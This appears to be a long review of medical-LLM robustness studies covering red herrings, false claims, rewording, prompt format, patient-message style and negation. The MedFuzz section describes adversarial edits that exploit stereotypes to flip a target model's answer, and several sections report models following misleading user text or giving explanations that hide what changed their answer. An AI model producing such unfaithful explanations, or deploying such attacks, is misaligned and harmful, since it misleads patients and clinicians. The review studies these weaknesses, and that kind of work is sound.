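The neurosurgery questions are not public, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training than the MedQA questions. Memorised exam text is therefore a less likely explanation for the result. However, the result does not independently confirm MedDistractQA, because the same group used the same method, including its use of terms from wrong answer options.

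### The added sentence is also a cue

The main weakness of MedDistractQA is that each added sentence names something from a wrong option. The sentence may lower accuracy by making the relevant facts harder to use, as any irrelevant text might, or by making the named option more attractive. Only the first effect is distraction in the ordinary sense, and the test cannot separate the two.

Vishwanath and colleagues do not report two useful controls. One would add similar sentences with a term from the correct option, and the other would add sentences with medical terms that appear in none of the options. If the first raised accuracy and the second had little effect, the cue would account for most of the drop in accuracy. The paper also does not report how often the models' new wrong answers were the option named in the added sentence, a figure that Jia and Liang gave for reading passages.

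The exam format may make a model more likely to use an irrelevant detail. Exam writers rarely include a sentence without a purpose, so it is reasonable to treat every detail as a possible clue. GPT-4o's use of the word "hint" suggests that it treated the joke as one, and a six-year-old's joke about single-stranded DNA does look like a deliberate clue. The same model might ignore the joke in a transcript of a consultation.

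When Vishwanath and colleagues explicitly told the models to ignore irrelevant information, accuracy did not change significantly. This counts against the explanation that the models were only following exam conventions, because the instruction should then have improved their accuracy.

Another problem is that some of the bystander sentences give a disease to a member of the patient's family, and family history is often real evidence. A mother's diabetes, for example, can affect a diagnosis. Vishwanath and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to avoid anything of clinical value, but they don't report having a clinician check whether it did.

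### Everyday details

The experiment by Cai and colleagues largely avoids the cue. Their cases have no answer options, so the ten added sentences could not name a wrong one, and they are about the patient's hobbies, work and daily life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these "red herrings", and a program inserted them at random between the original sentences. Each model had to name the diagnosis in its own words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the response matched the answer key.

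| Model | Clean | With red herrings | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9% | 79.4% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 70.5% | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6% | 59.1% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.0% | 57.8% | 3.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.7% | 56.3% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.0% | 36.2% | 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5% | 34.9% | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 29.5% | 9.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 35.0% | 28.6% | 6.4 |

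The five models that scored above 50% on the clean cases lost at most 3.5 points, while the other four lost at least 4.8. In MedDistractQA, too, models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose less. The losses for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma 27B were not statistically significant by the researchers' own test, so there is only weak evidence that everyday details harm the strongest of these models.

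In the granite-countertop case, Llama 3.1 8B based its diagnosis on the countertops. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also mentioned them in its reasoning, but labeled them irrelevant, called the patient's taste for documentaries "filler", and reached the correct diagnosis.

Cai and colleagues then varied the added text for two of the weaker models to find out what was causing the loss.

| Text added to the case | Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B |
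| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| One red herring | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Five red herrings, scattered | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| Ten red herrings, scattered | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Ten red herrings, in one block | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| Blank space in place of the ten | 39.0% | 39.9% |

The blank-space control barely changed either model's score, which suggests that length alone does not do the damage.

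The loss didn't grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant sentences added. Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.5 points with one sentence and more than 9 with five, but no more than that with ten. This may be partly because some cases are too short to hold ten. The published example from the ten-sentence test contains only six irrelevant sentences, one at each break between the sentences of the opening paragraph. If the program adds at most one sentence at each break, the five- and ten-sentence versions of a short case would differ by fewer than five sentences.

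Grouping the irrelevant sentences in one block, instead of scattering them through the case, tests whether their position matters. If only their content did harm, both arrangements would lower accuracy equally. In both models, the block lowered accuracy by a little under two-thirds as much as scattering did. Scattering may do more harm because it separates symptoms and test results that belong together, or a block of small talk may be easier to recognise as a digression. The difference between the two arrangements is only 3.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.0 for Mixtral, and on 512 cases the smaller difference could easily be chance.

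A rough comparison with MedDistractQA suggests that much of the drop in scores there comes from the cue, a term taken from a wrong option. One everyday sentence lowered these two models' scores by 3.5 and 1.7 points, while one sentence with such a term lowered the scores of general open models by about 11 points on average. The comparison is inexact because the models differ and naming a diagnosis freely is harder than choosing from a list. A direct test would give the same models both kinds of sentence in the same format.

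### Textbook passages as a source of distraction

Retrieval systems, which add reference text to a prompt to help the model answer, can also add irrelevant text. Vishwanath and colleagues tested retrieval with *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. A program converted each MedQA question and each textbook paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. For each question, it added to the prompt the paragraph whose vector was closest in direction to the question's, as measured by cosine similarity.

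Most models did worse, with changes in accuracy ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. The average loss was slightly smaller than in MedDistractQA. Models that lost more accuracy with the textbook paragraph also tended to lose more with the added sentences, but the link was weak and explained only 17% to 18% of the variation between models.

The researchers did not measure whether the retrieved paragraphs were relevant, so their experiment doesn't establish their interpretation that retrieved text can distract in the same way as an irrelevant sentence. They call the retrieved text high-quality context in one place but introduce the experiment as a test of poor retrieval in another. A paragraph about the right organ may have a vector similar to the question's but contain nothing about the point being tested.

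Using paragraphs lower down the similarity ranking made no significant difference to accuracy in tests with six models. If the top paragraph were usually the most useful, accuracy should have fallen as the rank got worse. The simplest explanation is that the search often failed to find helpful text. This is a reason to be wary of adding a textbook paragraph automatically, but it provides little evidence about systems that check passages before using them.

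### Edits chosen because they work

MedDistractQA adds one prepared sentence to a question, regardless of how the model would have answered. An earlier method, *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), keeps editing a question until the model gets it wrong. The idea comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it unexpected input until something breaks.

MedFuzz uses two models, an attacker and a target. The attacker, GPT-4, is given the correct answer and may add only patient characteristics to the question, such as income, occupation, habits or country of origin. It is instructed to exploit stereotypes and misconceptions without changing the correct answer. The target answers the edited question, explains its reasoning and gives its confidence in each option. If the answer is still correct, the attacker uses this reply to analyse why the edit failed and tries another. The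 target receives each version as a new question, with no record of the earlier ones. The process stops when the target answers incorrectly or after a set number of attempts (five in the main experiment).

In the main example, a six-year-old African American boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain. His blood contains elongated, curved cells, and the correct answer is sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his family is poor, that he often visits hospital for minor complaints, and that his parents use herbal remedies and come from a region where haemoglobin C is common. Haemoglobin C is an inherited variant of the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The target, GPT-3.5, changed its answer to haemoglobin C.

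Some of these details are relevant. Ness and colleagues concede that the family and regional history makes some of the wrong options more likely, though they argue that a doctor should wait for test results before acting on it. The vignette also refers to a picture of a haemoglobin test that would identify the variant. A model that reads only text can't see the picture, so it has more reason to rely on the family history.

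As with CatAttack, repeated attempts give the target more chances to make a random mistake. Ness and colleagues therefore designed a test for individual cases. The attacker writes 30 control edits with the same sentence structure and length as the successful edit but different content. For example, the immigrant parents become researchers and the herbal remedies become modern treatments.

Let p₀ be the target's probability of choosing the correct answer to the original question, p_a its probability after the successful edit, and p_c its probability after a control edit. The significance level is the share of control edits for which

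|p_c − p₀| ≥ |p_a − p₀|,

that is, the share that changed the probability at least as much as the successful edit did. In the sickle cell case none of the 30 did, so the value is below 1/30, or about 0.03.

The other cases chosen for the test gave much weaker results, with values from 0.1 to 0.63. (Ness and colleagues say they tested four cases but list five values.) Even if none of four edits had a real effect, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that at least one would beat all 30 of its controls. The control edits also aren't entirely neutral. One places the parents in a region with more malaria, where the sickle cell gene is common, so a model may associate that detail with the correct answer.

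MedFuzz is useful for finding possible weaknesses, but the drop in overall accuracy after five attempts does not estimate how often an ordinary detail causes a mistake. Even after these attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as the average human candidate, whose score Ness and colleagues put at 76.6%.

The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about a model's stated reasoning. When an edit changed the answer, 10% to 20% of the explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mentioned none of the added information. Ness and colleagues treat these explanations as hiding the true cause of the change. Some of the changes were probably random, so no added detail had caused them. But if added details caused the rest, counting the explanations that cite one would underestimate how often such details affect the answer.

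### Irrelevant text and false text

The largest drops come from tests where the added text supports a wrong answer. These tests measure how far a model trusts information from its user. A model can fail the tests even if it judges relevance well, because the added text is clearly about the question.

*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 1,273 MedQA questions and sent a follow-up message after each answer. Some messages asked the model to check its answer. Others said that a colleague or an answer checker favoured a specific wrong option. A third group contained a passage of four to ten sentences written by GPT-4.1. The most damaging version presented a passage supporting the second-best option as relevant information the user had found.

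| Model | First answer | After a request to check | After a wrong suggestion | After a passage for a wrong option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.0% | 89.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 32.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 84.4% | 69.1% | 27.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 64.1% | 54.2% | 24.4% |

The columns for requests to check and for wrong suggestions each show averages over five wordings. The requests to check serve as a control, and they show that a second message by itself does little harm to four of the five models. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, which fell to 69.6% when the message asked it to remove any assumptions that went beyond the question.

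With the passage added, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.5%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. The passage led the model to choose a particular wrong option, since confusion alone would have left its score near 25%.

Manczak and colleagues conclude that models resist misleading text in the first message but not in later ones. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of position, because the misleading text also differed. The first-message tests mainly used short suggestions of a wrong answer and never included the persuasive passages used in later messages. Those passages might have done similar damage in the original question.

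The published examples raise doubts about whether the added passages were medically accurate and compatible with the correct answer, as intended. In one example, a man with bladder cancer loses his hearing after chemotherapy. The likely cause is cisplatin, which damages DNA by linking its strands. According to the added passage, doxorubicin can damage hearing by producing free radicals, but doxorubicin is known chiefly for damaging the heart. GPT-4.1 still answered correctly when the passage had one or ten sentences, but incorrectly when it had twenty.

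Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used deliberately false claims in *MedMisBench*. They took 10,932 questions from five collections, including MedQA, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write a sentence supporting each wrong option. In the main test, the model being tested sees the question with one of these sentences. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning, for eleven configurations in total. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%.

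The main measure, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, averaged 51.5%. In most of these cases, the model switched to the option that the false sentence supported. The results differed greatly by type of claim.

| Type of added claim | Average of all configurations | GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant or exaggerated detail | 20.9% | 8.1% | 20.8% |
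| False reading of a real clue | 50.4% | 34.8% | 65.4% |
| Reversed order or relationship | 53.4% | 36.4% | 68.9% |
| False numerical threshold | 60.9% | 48.2% | 74.0% |
| Invented exception or warning | 64.1% | 47.1% | 79.9% |

The first row comes closest to a test of irrelevant text, and it has by far the lowest rates. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, an invented exception overturned almost six times as many correct answers as an irrelevant detail. Even the 8.1% probably overstates the effect of irrelevant details. The measure counts only answers that became wrong, not those that became right, so it includes some random changes. The generator also had instructions to push the reader towards a wrong option with every type of claim.

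The types of claim were also used with different types of question. For example, invented exceptions need a question about treatment, while irrelevant details need a long patient story. The questions may therefore explain some of the gap between the rows, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the average differs threefold and the difference is in the same direction for every configuration.

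The stated source of the claim also mattered, and this comparison is fairer because Zhou and colleagues assigned sources at random. Claims attributed to the patient overturned 18.5% of correct answers, compared with 65.2% for claims with no stated source and 69.5% for claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note.

Some of this trust is reasonable. Exam takers accept the facts stated in a question, and a doctor who reads that a hospital protocol forbids a drug would normally take it seriously. A model can't check whether such a protocol exists. Zhou and colleagues did not ask doctors to answer the altered questions, so there is no human score to help judge how much trust is too much.

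A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of 89 altered questions and judged that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84.3% of them. If the sample is representative, the remaining questions are too few to explain the main result, because even if the models had failed all of them, they would still have failed more than 40% of the sound ones.

Zhou and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably protect the models from false claims. At a higher reasoning level, the share of overturned answers fell from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Warning the models that the added text might be false or irrelevant lowered the share by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models they tried it on, but many failures remained.

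## Rewording that leaves the medical content unchanged

Unlike a false claim or a medical term taken from a wrong option, rewording gives a model no reason to change its answer.

Most models lose little accuracy when someone rewords an exam question. In the test by Cai and colleagues, the average drop was about 2 percentage points. Studies that changed the instructions around a question, or the way a patient writes, found larger effects, but in several of them the edit changed more than the wording.

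### Clinical shorthand and spoken style

Besides the version with everyday details, Cai and colleagues made two reworded versions of their 512 MedQA cases. For the first, a program replaced words with abbreviations from a published list based on clinical notes, so that "patient" became "pt" and "hypertension" became "htn". For the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote each case in a less formal style. The kidney case begins "So, we've got a 61-year-old gentleman who, uh", and continues like one doctor talking to another.

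| Model | Change with abbreviations | Change after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.8 points | −2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | −3.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.9 | −3.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −3.6 | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | −1.4 | +1.3 |

Four models had statistically significant losses, the same four on both sets: MedGemma 27B, Qwen3 4B, Mixtral and Llama 3.1 8B. None of these losses would remain significant after a strict correction for testing nine models at once. But 15 of the 18 changes are losses, so a small real effect is likely.

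Accuracy fell by an average of 2.1 points on each set, about half the loss from everyday details. Medical training did not visibly reduce the loss. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, lost more than 3 points on both sets, while Llama 4 Scout, a general model with similar accuracy on the clean cases, lost 0.1 and 2.1 points.

Some of the abbreviations would slow a doctor down too. The program matched strings of letters without regard to context, so "Two weeks" became "ll wks" and "she" became "sh". The list gives the second pairing a frequency of only 0.7% in clinical notes. Cai and colleagues report that a clinician checked the rewritten cases, but they report no such check of the abbreviated ones.

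The clinician judged all 51 rewritten cases in the sample equivalent to the originals. But Claude's instructions allowed it to add "contextual details" that didn't change the core meaning, and the rewritten kidney case calls the biopsy finding "characteristic" and the creatinine "quite high". Hints like these could make the cases easier and so hide some of the harm from the new style.

Rewording can also raise a score. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about drug labels, clinical trials and treatment guidelines. Paraphrasing the questions changed every model's scores more than adding typing errors did. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on all three kinds of document, including by 23% on guidelines. The score of OpenAI's o1 fell by 9% on drug labels and rose by 12% on clinical trials. The original wording of a question isn't necessarily the clearest, so a test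 with a single rewording partly measures how good that rewording is.

Drug names allow a cleaner test, because a brand name and a generic name can refer to the same substance. For example, the naproxen that the man in the kidney case takes is sold in the United States as Aleve. In 2024, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues swapped brand and generic names in MedQA and MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Cai and colleagues cite the study as finding that performance dropped on both. The swap barely changes a question's style or length, so the drop suggests that the models had associated some medical facts more strongly with one name than with the other.

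### The order of the facts

An exam vignette usually gives the patient's age and complaint first, then the history, examination and laboratory results, whereas hospital information arrives in whatever order the tests come back. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager and colleagues (2024) tested the leading open models of the time on real patient cases (2,400, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*). They found that a model's diagnosis could change when the same information came in a different order.

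Hager and colleagues found that the models were sensitive to both the order and the amount of information. Only the change of order counts as rewording, since a case with fewer test results is a different case. The best order may depend on the diagnosis, which the doctor doesn't yet have, so nobody can fix the problem by choosing an order in advance.

### The instructions around the question

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) changed the prompt around the exam questions but not the questions themselves. They tested MedGemma 4B on 4,183 four-option questions from MedMCQA.

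| Prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Direct question | 47.6% |
| Minimal prompt asking only for the answer | 43.0% |
| Request to reason step by step | 41.9% |
| Three worked examples, with step-by-step reasoning | 40.8% |
| Three worked examples, direct answers | 35.7% |

These differences are much larger than the losses from rewriting MedQA, though no medical fact in the test question changed. The step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy by a net 5.7 points. It turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into correct ones, so 30% of the results changed. McNemar's statistic is about 45, far more than chance would produce.

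Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the loss to long reasoning that leads to wrong answers. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, MedGemma correctly named the poisoning and its antidote, atropine, but then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

The scoring may also account for some of the loss. The researchers limited replies to 256 tokens, which could cut off a long chain of thought before it reached an answer, and they marked a reply wrong if their program couldn't extract a letter from it. When they skipped the written reply and compared the scores of the tokens A, B, C and D, accuracy rose to 51.8%, higher than with any prompt in the table. This is consistent with some errors coming from the written reply and its extraction.

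The larger MedGemma 27B scored 64.5% with the same token-based method. Sadanandan and Behzadan compare this with the model's 38.2% in written replies and conclude that it has far more knowledge than its text shows. But the two figures can't be compared, because the 38.2% comes from a different test, PubMedQA, which consists of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.

The worked examples lowered accuracy more than any other prompt in the table, though reordering the answer options lowered it even more. The worked examples also made the model's choice of letters more lopsided. The researchers measured this by taking, for each letter, the gap between how often the model chose it and how often it was correct, and averaging the four gaps. This average rose from 0.14 to 0.47. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always answers A, the most lopsided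 pattern possible, scores only 0.375, so 0.47 looks like a mistake in the formula or the calculation. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on this measure.

In the PubMedQA test, Sadanandan and Behzadan also cut the abstracts in half. MedGemma 4B scored 45.8% with the whole abstract, 44.5% with one half and 13.8% with the other. According to their description of the method, the version scoring 44.5% kept the final half. The other results support this, since the model scored 41.9% with only the concluding sentences and 28.9% with only the introductory ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan nevertheless conclude that the beginning matters most and advise developers to cut text from the end, which is probably backwards. Half an abstract has lost content, so this result doesn't measure sensitivity to form.

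### Typing errors, tone and gender in patient messages

Patients word medical questions differently from people who write exams. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered messages from two collections. One pairs cancer records invented by GPT-4 with patients' questions, and the other consists of health questions posted on Reddit. They excluded conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, which left 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts.

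The researchers changed each message in nine ways. A program inserted typing errors at 3% of the characters, added extra spaces or line breaks, changed full stops to exclamation marks, or put everything in capitals or in lower case. Llama 3 8B made the other four changes, which were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure, and adding what the researchers call "colorful" language. For example, a cancer patient's report of a rash became "I think I've developed a rash" in the unsure version and began with "Oh god" in the colorful one.

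Four models answered each message three times: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Llama 3 8B then extracted from each reply whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the variation between repeated answers to an unchanged message. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

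| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home, wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
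| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

All nine changes made the advice less stable, and most also pushed it towards less care. The exception was typing errors, which changed the advice about as often as the others but did not significantly push it towards managing at home. Advice about seeing a clinician or ordering a resource changed less often, by at most 5.4 and 6.9 points respectively. Colourful language again had the largest effect.

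The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a rise of 7 to 9 percent in suggestions that patients manage their condition at home. In the paper, that range is how often the advice changed at all. The paper gives the average shift towards home care as 4.6 points, and the plain mean of the nine figures in the table is 3.8.

Overall accuracy on the patient messages did not change, so if more patients were wrongly told they could stay at home, fewer must have been wrongly told to go to a clinic. An accuracy score counts both mistakes equally, though sending a healthy person to a clinic usually does much less harm than keeping a sick one away.

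Some edits changed the medical content. A patient who "thinks" she has a rash gives weaker evidence than one who reports having it. Gender can matter even for conditions that affect both sexes. In one of the published Reddit examples, a 55-year-old woman asks when an irregular heartbeat would require medicine to prevent strokes, and a widely used score for that decision has counted female sex as a risk factor. The example of a message with gender "removed" still contains the line "Gender: male", although the original patient was female. Changing the case of letters or adding extra spaces avoids these problems, so the effects of those edits are better evidence.

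Women fared worse than men on several measures. The models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women, and wrongly told more women than men that they didn't need a visit. With extra white space in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but wrong changes towards less care were more common for women.

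The men and women in these collections have different illnesses, which may partly explain a gap between the groups. Comparing the advice for male and female versions of the same message would isolate gender better. Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and found gaps between the guessed groups too. Even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so the guessed groups differ in something other than actual gender. That difference may be urgency, since in the cancer collection GPT-4 never advised urgent action for a patient it had guessed to be female.

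A second test applied seven of the nine changes to 1,333 diagnostic cases, mostly from MedQA. Accuracy did fall, by an average of 7.5 points on the written vignettes and 7.6 points when a simulated patient gave the same facts over several turns. These two drops are nearly the same, although the paper describes the problem as amplified in conversation.

A fall of 7.7 points from putting the vignettes in lower case is hard to reconcile with the results of Cai and colleagues, whose complete rewriting lowered no model's score by more than 3.6 points. The two studies used different models, but it is also odd that edits as unlike each other as exclamation marks and a change of gender all lowered scores by between 5 and 9 points. A difference in procedure between the clean and altered runs could produce that pattern.

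Repeating the patient-message test at temperature zero doesn't settle the size of the effect, because the appendix's text and table disagree. The text gives a 24% rate of changed advice for altered messages, against an assumed zero for unchanged ones, but the table lists 24% for the unchanged messages. By the table's figures, colourful language adds only 1.5 percentage points for the question about managing at home, and capitals add 0.2.

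Testing people on the same edited text would show whether these edits are as harmless as they look. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work, then under review, clinicians were unaffected by changes that affected the models.

### Members of the public describing a case

In all of these tests, a program or another model wrote the altered text. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which people did the describing. The University of Oxford trial had 1,298 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom.

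Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider in each scenario. Each participant received up to two scenarios, written as though they were happening to the reader. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet before replying. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a health website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

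| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did better at naming a condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that more than 40% of the control group did so. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

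Much of the drop happened after the model had answered. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Only the first part of the drop, from about 95% to about 70%, could be related to how people described the case.

Even that part reflects missing facts as well as wording. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never added more symptoms. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, which no rewording would have supplied. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

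Participants also asked different questions from those the researchers used when testing the models alone. Some asked only whether stress could be the cause, which calls for a narrower answer than a request for all relevant conditions. The trial was not designed to isolate the effect of wording, which would require giving the models lay descriptions that keep every fact of the scenario and asking the same question.

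Its best-known example has the same difficulty. Two participants were describing the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Science News reports that one had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the chatbot told them to seek emergency care. The other had a "terrible headache", and the chatbot suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room.

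The word "suddenly" is medical content, because a headache that reaches full strength within moments is the classic sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor would also find the first account more alarming. The second answer was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. But one conversation per wording is too few to tell how much of the difference came from the words and how much from the randomness in GPT-4o's replies.

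The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three main problems, one of which is that chatbots gave very different answers to slightly different questions. The trial gives examples of this but doesn't measure how often it happened.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and they did well in different scenarios than people. Text reworded by Claude or Llama may likewise be a poor substitute for the way patients write.

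The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by CNA, replied that the company had since retired the model in the study and that its current models answer health questions significantly better, citing internal data. The spokesperson also said that ChatGPT had become roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Such questions should help when a user leaves out where the pain is, but they help less when a user has given all the facts in unusual words.

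NDTV (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of 52% of the simulated emergencies in an independent study by Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York. The study is relevant to OpenAI's claim of better advice in general, but it used prepared cases, so it can't show how well the product handles a case described by an ordinary person.

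## Negated and reversed questions

Rewording a question should not change a model's answer, but some edits are meant to change it. Polarity inversion negates the question, as in "Which of these is not a dog?" Direction reversal asks about a known fact but swaps what is given with what is asked for, so that "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" becomes "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

Negated and reversed questions test different abilities. A model can have the relevant facts about dogs and still get a negated question about them wrong because it fails to apply the "not". Reversed questions test recall, since a model may interpret the question correctly but be unable to retrieve the fact in the reverse direction.

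Small models often answer a negated question as if the "not" were missing. The strongest current models do much better when the negation is clear, but they give unexpected answers to some wordings that people might also find ambiguous.

### What a model that ignores "not" would score

Take a question with two options, where negating it makes the other option correct. A model that ignores "not" gives the same answer both times, so it gets the negated question right exactly when it got the original wrong:

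accuracy on negated questions = 1 − accuracy on original questions.

A model that scores 90% on the originals would score 10% on the negated versions, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and a model that knows more would score even lower.

Typed decision models fit this formula almost exactly. These small models take an input, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Developers use them for jobs such as routing support tickets and moderating content. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested four of them on seven sets of yes/no questions, then put "Is it false that" in front of each question. One of the four, LAYA-TD, scored 64.19% on the originals and 35.76% on the negated versions, which add up to 99.95%.

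| Model | Original | Negated | Negated, with a warning | Same yes or no both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAYA-TD | 64.2% | 35.8% | 35.5% | 98.3% |
| LAYA-EN | 65.8% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 98.2% |
| LAYA-ML | 64.4% | 37.2% | 36.9% | 96.6% |
| VON | 73.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 41.1% | 42.5% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.2% | 27.8% | 35.4% | 79.7% |

The two Qwen models are ordinary language models that Azizi and colleagues included for comparison. VON was the most accurate of the six on the original questions and the least accurate on the negated ones, as the formula predicts. Explicitly telling the typed models to pay attention to the question's polarity made almost no difference.

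VON was also unaffected when Azizi and colleagues renamed the answer options, because its software never shows it the names. Passing one robustness test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass another. A developer who asks "Is it false that the request is authorised?" may get the opposite of the right answer, with the model's usual confidence. The results cover only open models, not Jev, the commercial product that introduced this format in September 2026.

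Two accuracies that add up to 100% don't prove that a model ignores "not", because a model that guesses scores 50% on both versions. The larger Qwen model's accuracies add up to 97%, although it changed its yes or no on about 20% of the questions. The published figures imply that it changed about 12% of its right answers and 38% of its wrong ones. If the original answer was wrong, changing it for the negated question gives another wrong answer, so the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out in the total. The negation may have changed mostly answers the model was unsure of. A test should therefore report how often the answer changes as well as the two accuracies.

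The formula also works only for questions with two options, because adding "not" to a question with four would make three of them correct. Exam writers who want to keep four options rewrite them so that three fit the description and one doesn't. For the patient who sneezes every April, a question might read "All of the following support a pollen allergy except", followed by itchy eyes, relief by June, sneezing outdoors and a high fever.

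"Least likely" is another way to ask for a single answer. It can keep the original options, but someone has to rank the wrong ones, because the exam's answer key gives only the best option. A model that ignores "least" would choose the most likely option. If it gets a share *a* of the original questions right and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, its accuracy on the new version is

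(1 − *a*) / 3.

For a model that scores 90% on the originals, that is about 3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Early systems and larger models

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained a version of BERT on each of five collections of reading questions. They negated every test question, for example by changing "is" to "isn't" or inserting "never", so "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". They kept the old answer key, so a high score on the negated questions means the model was still giving the old answers.

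| Collection | F1 on original questions | F1 of the old answers after negation | Share of the original score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 68.9 | 94% |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 52.3 | 87% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 42.0 | 72% |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 16.1 | 48% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 2.0 | 3% |

The last column is one F1 score divided by another. F1 gives partial credit, so the column does not measure exactly how often the systems returned the original answer, although Sen and Saffari describe it that way. The percentages still show that four of the five systems largely ignored the negation.

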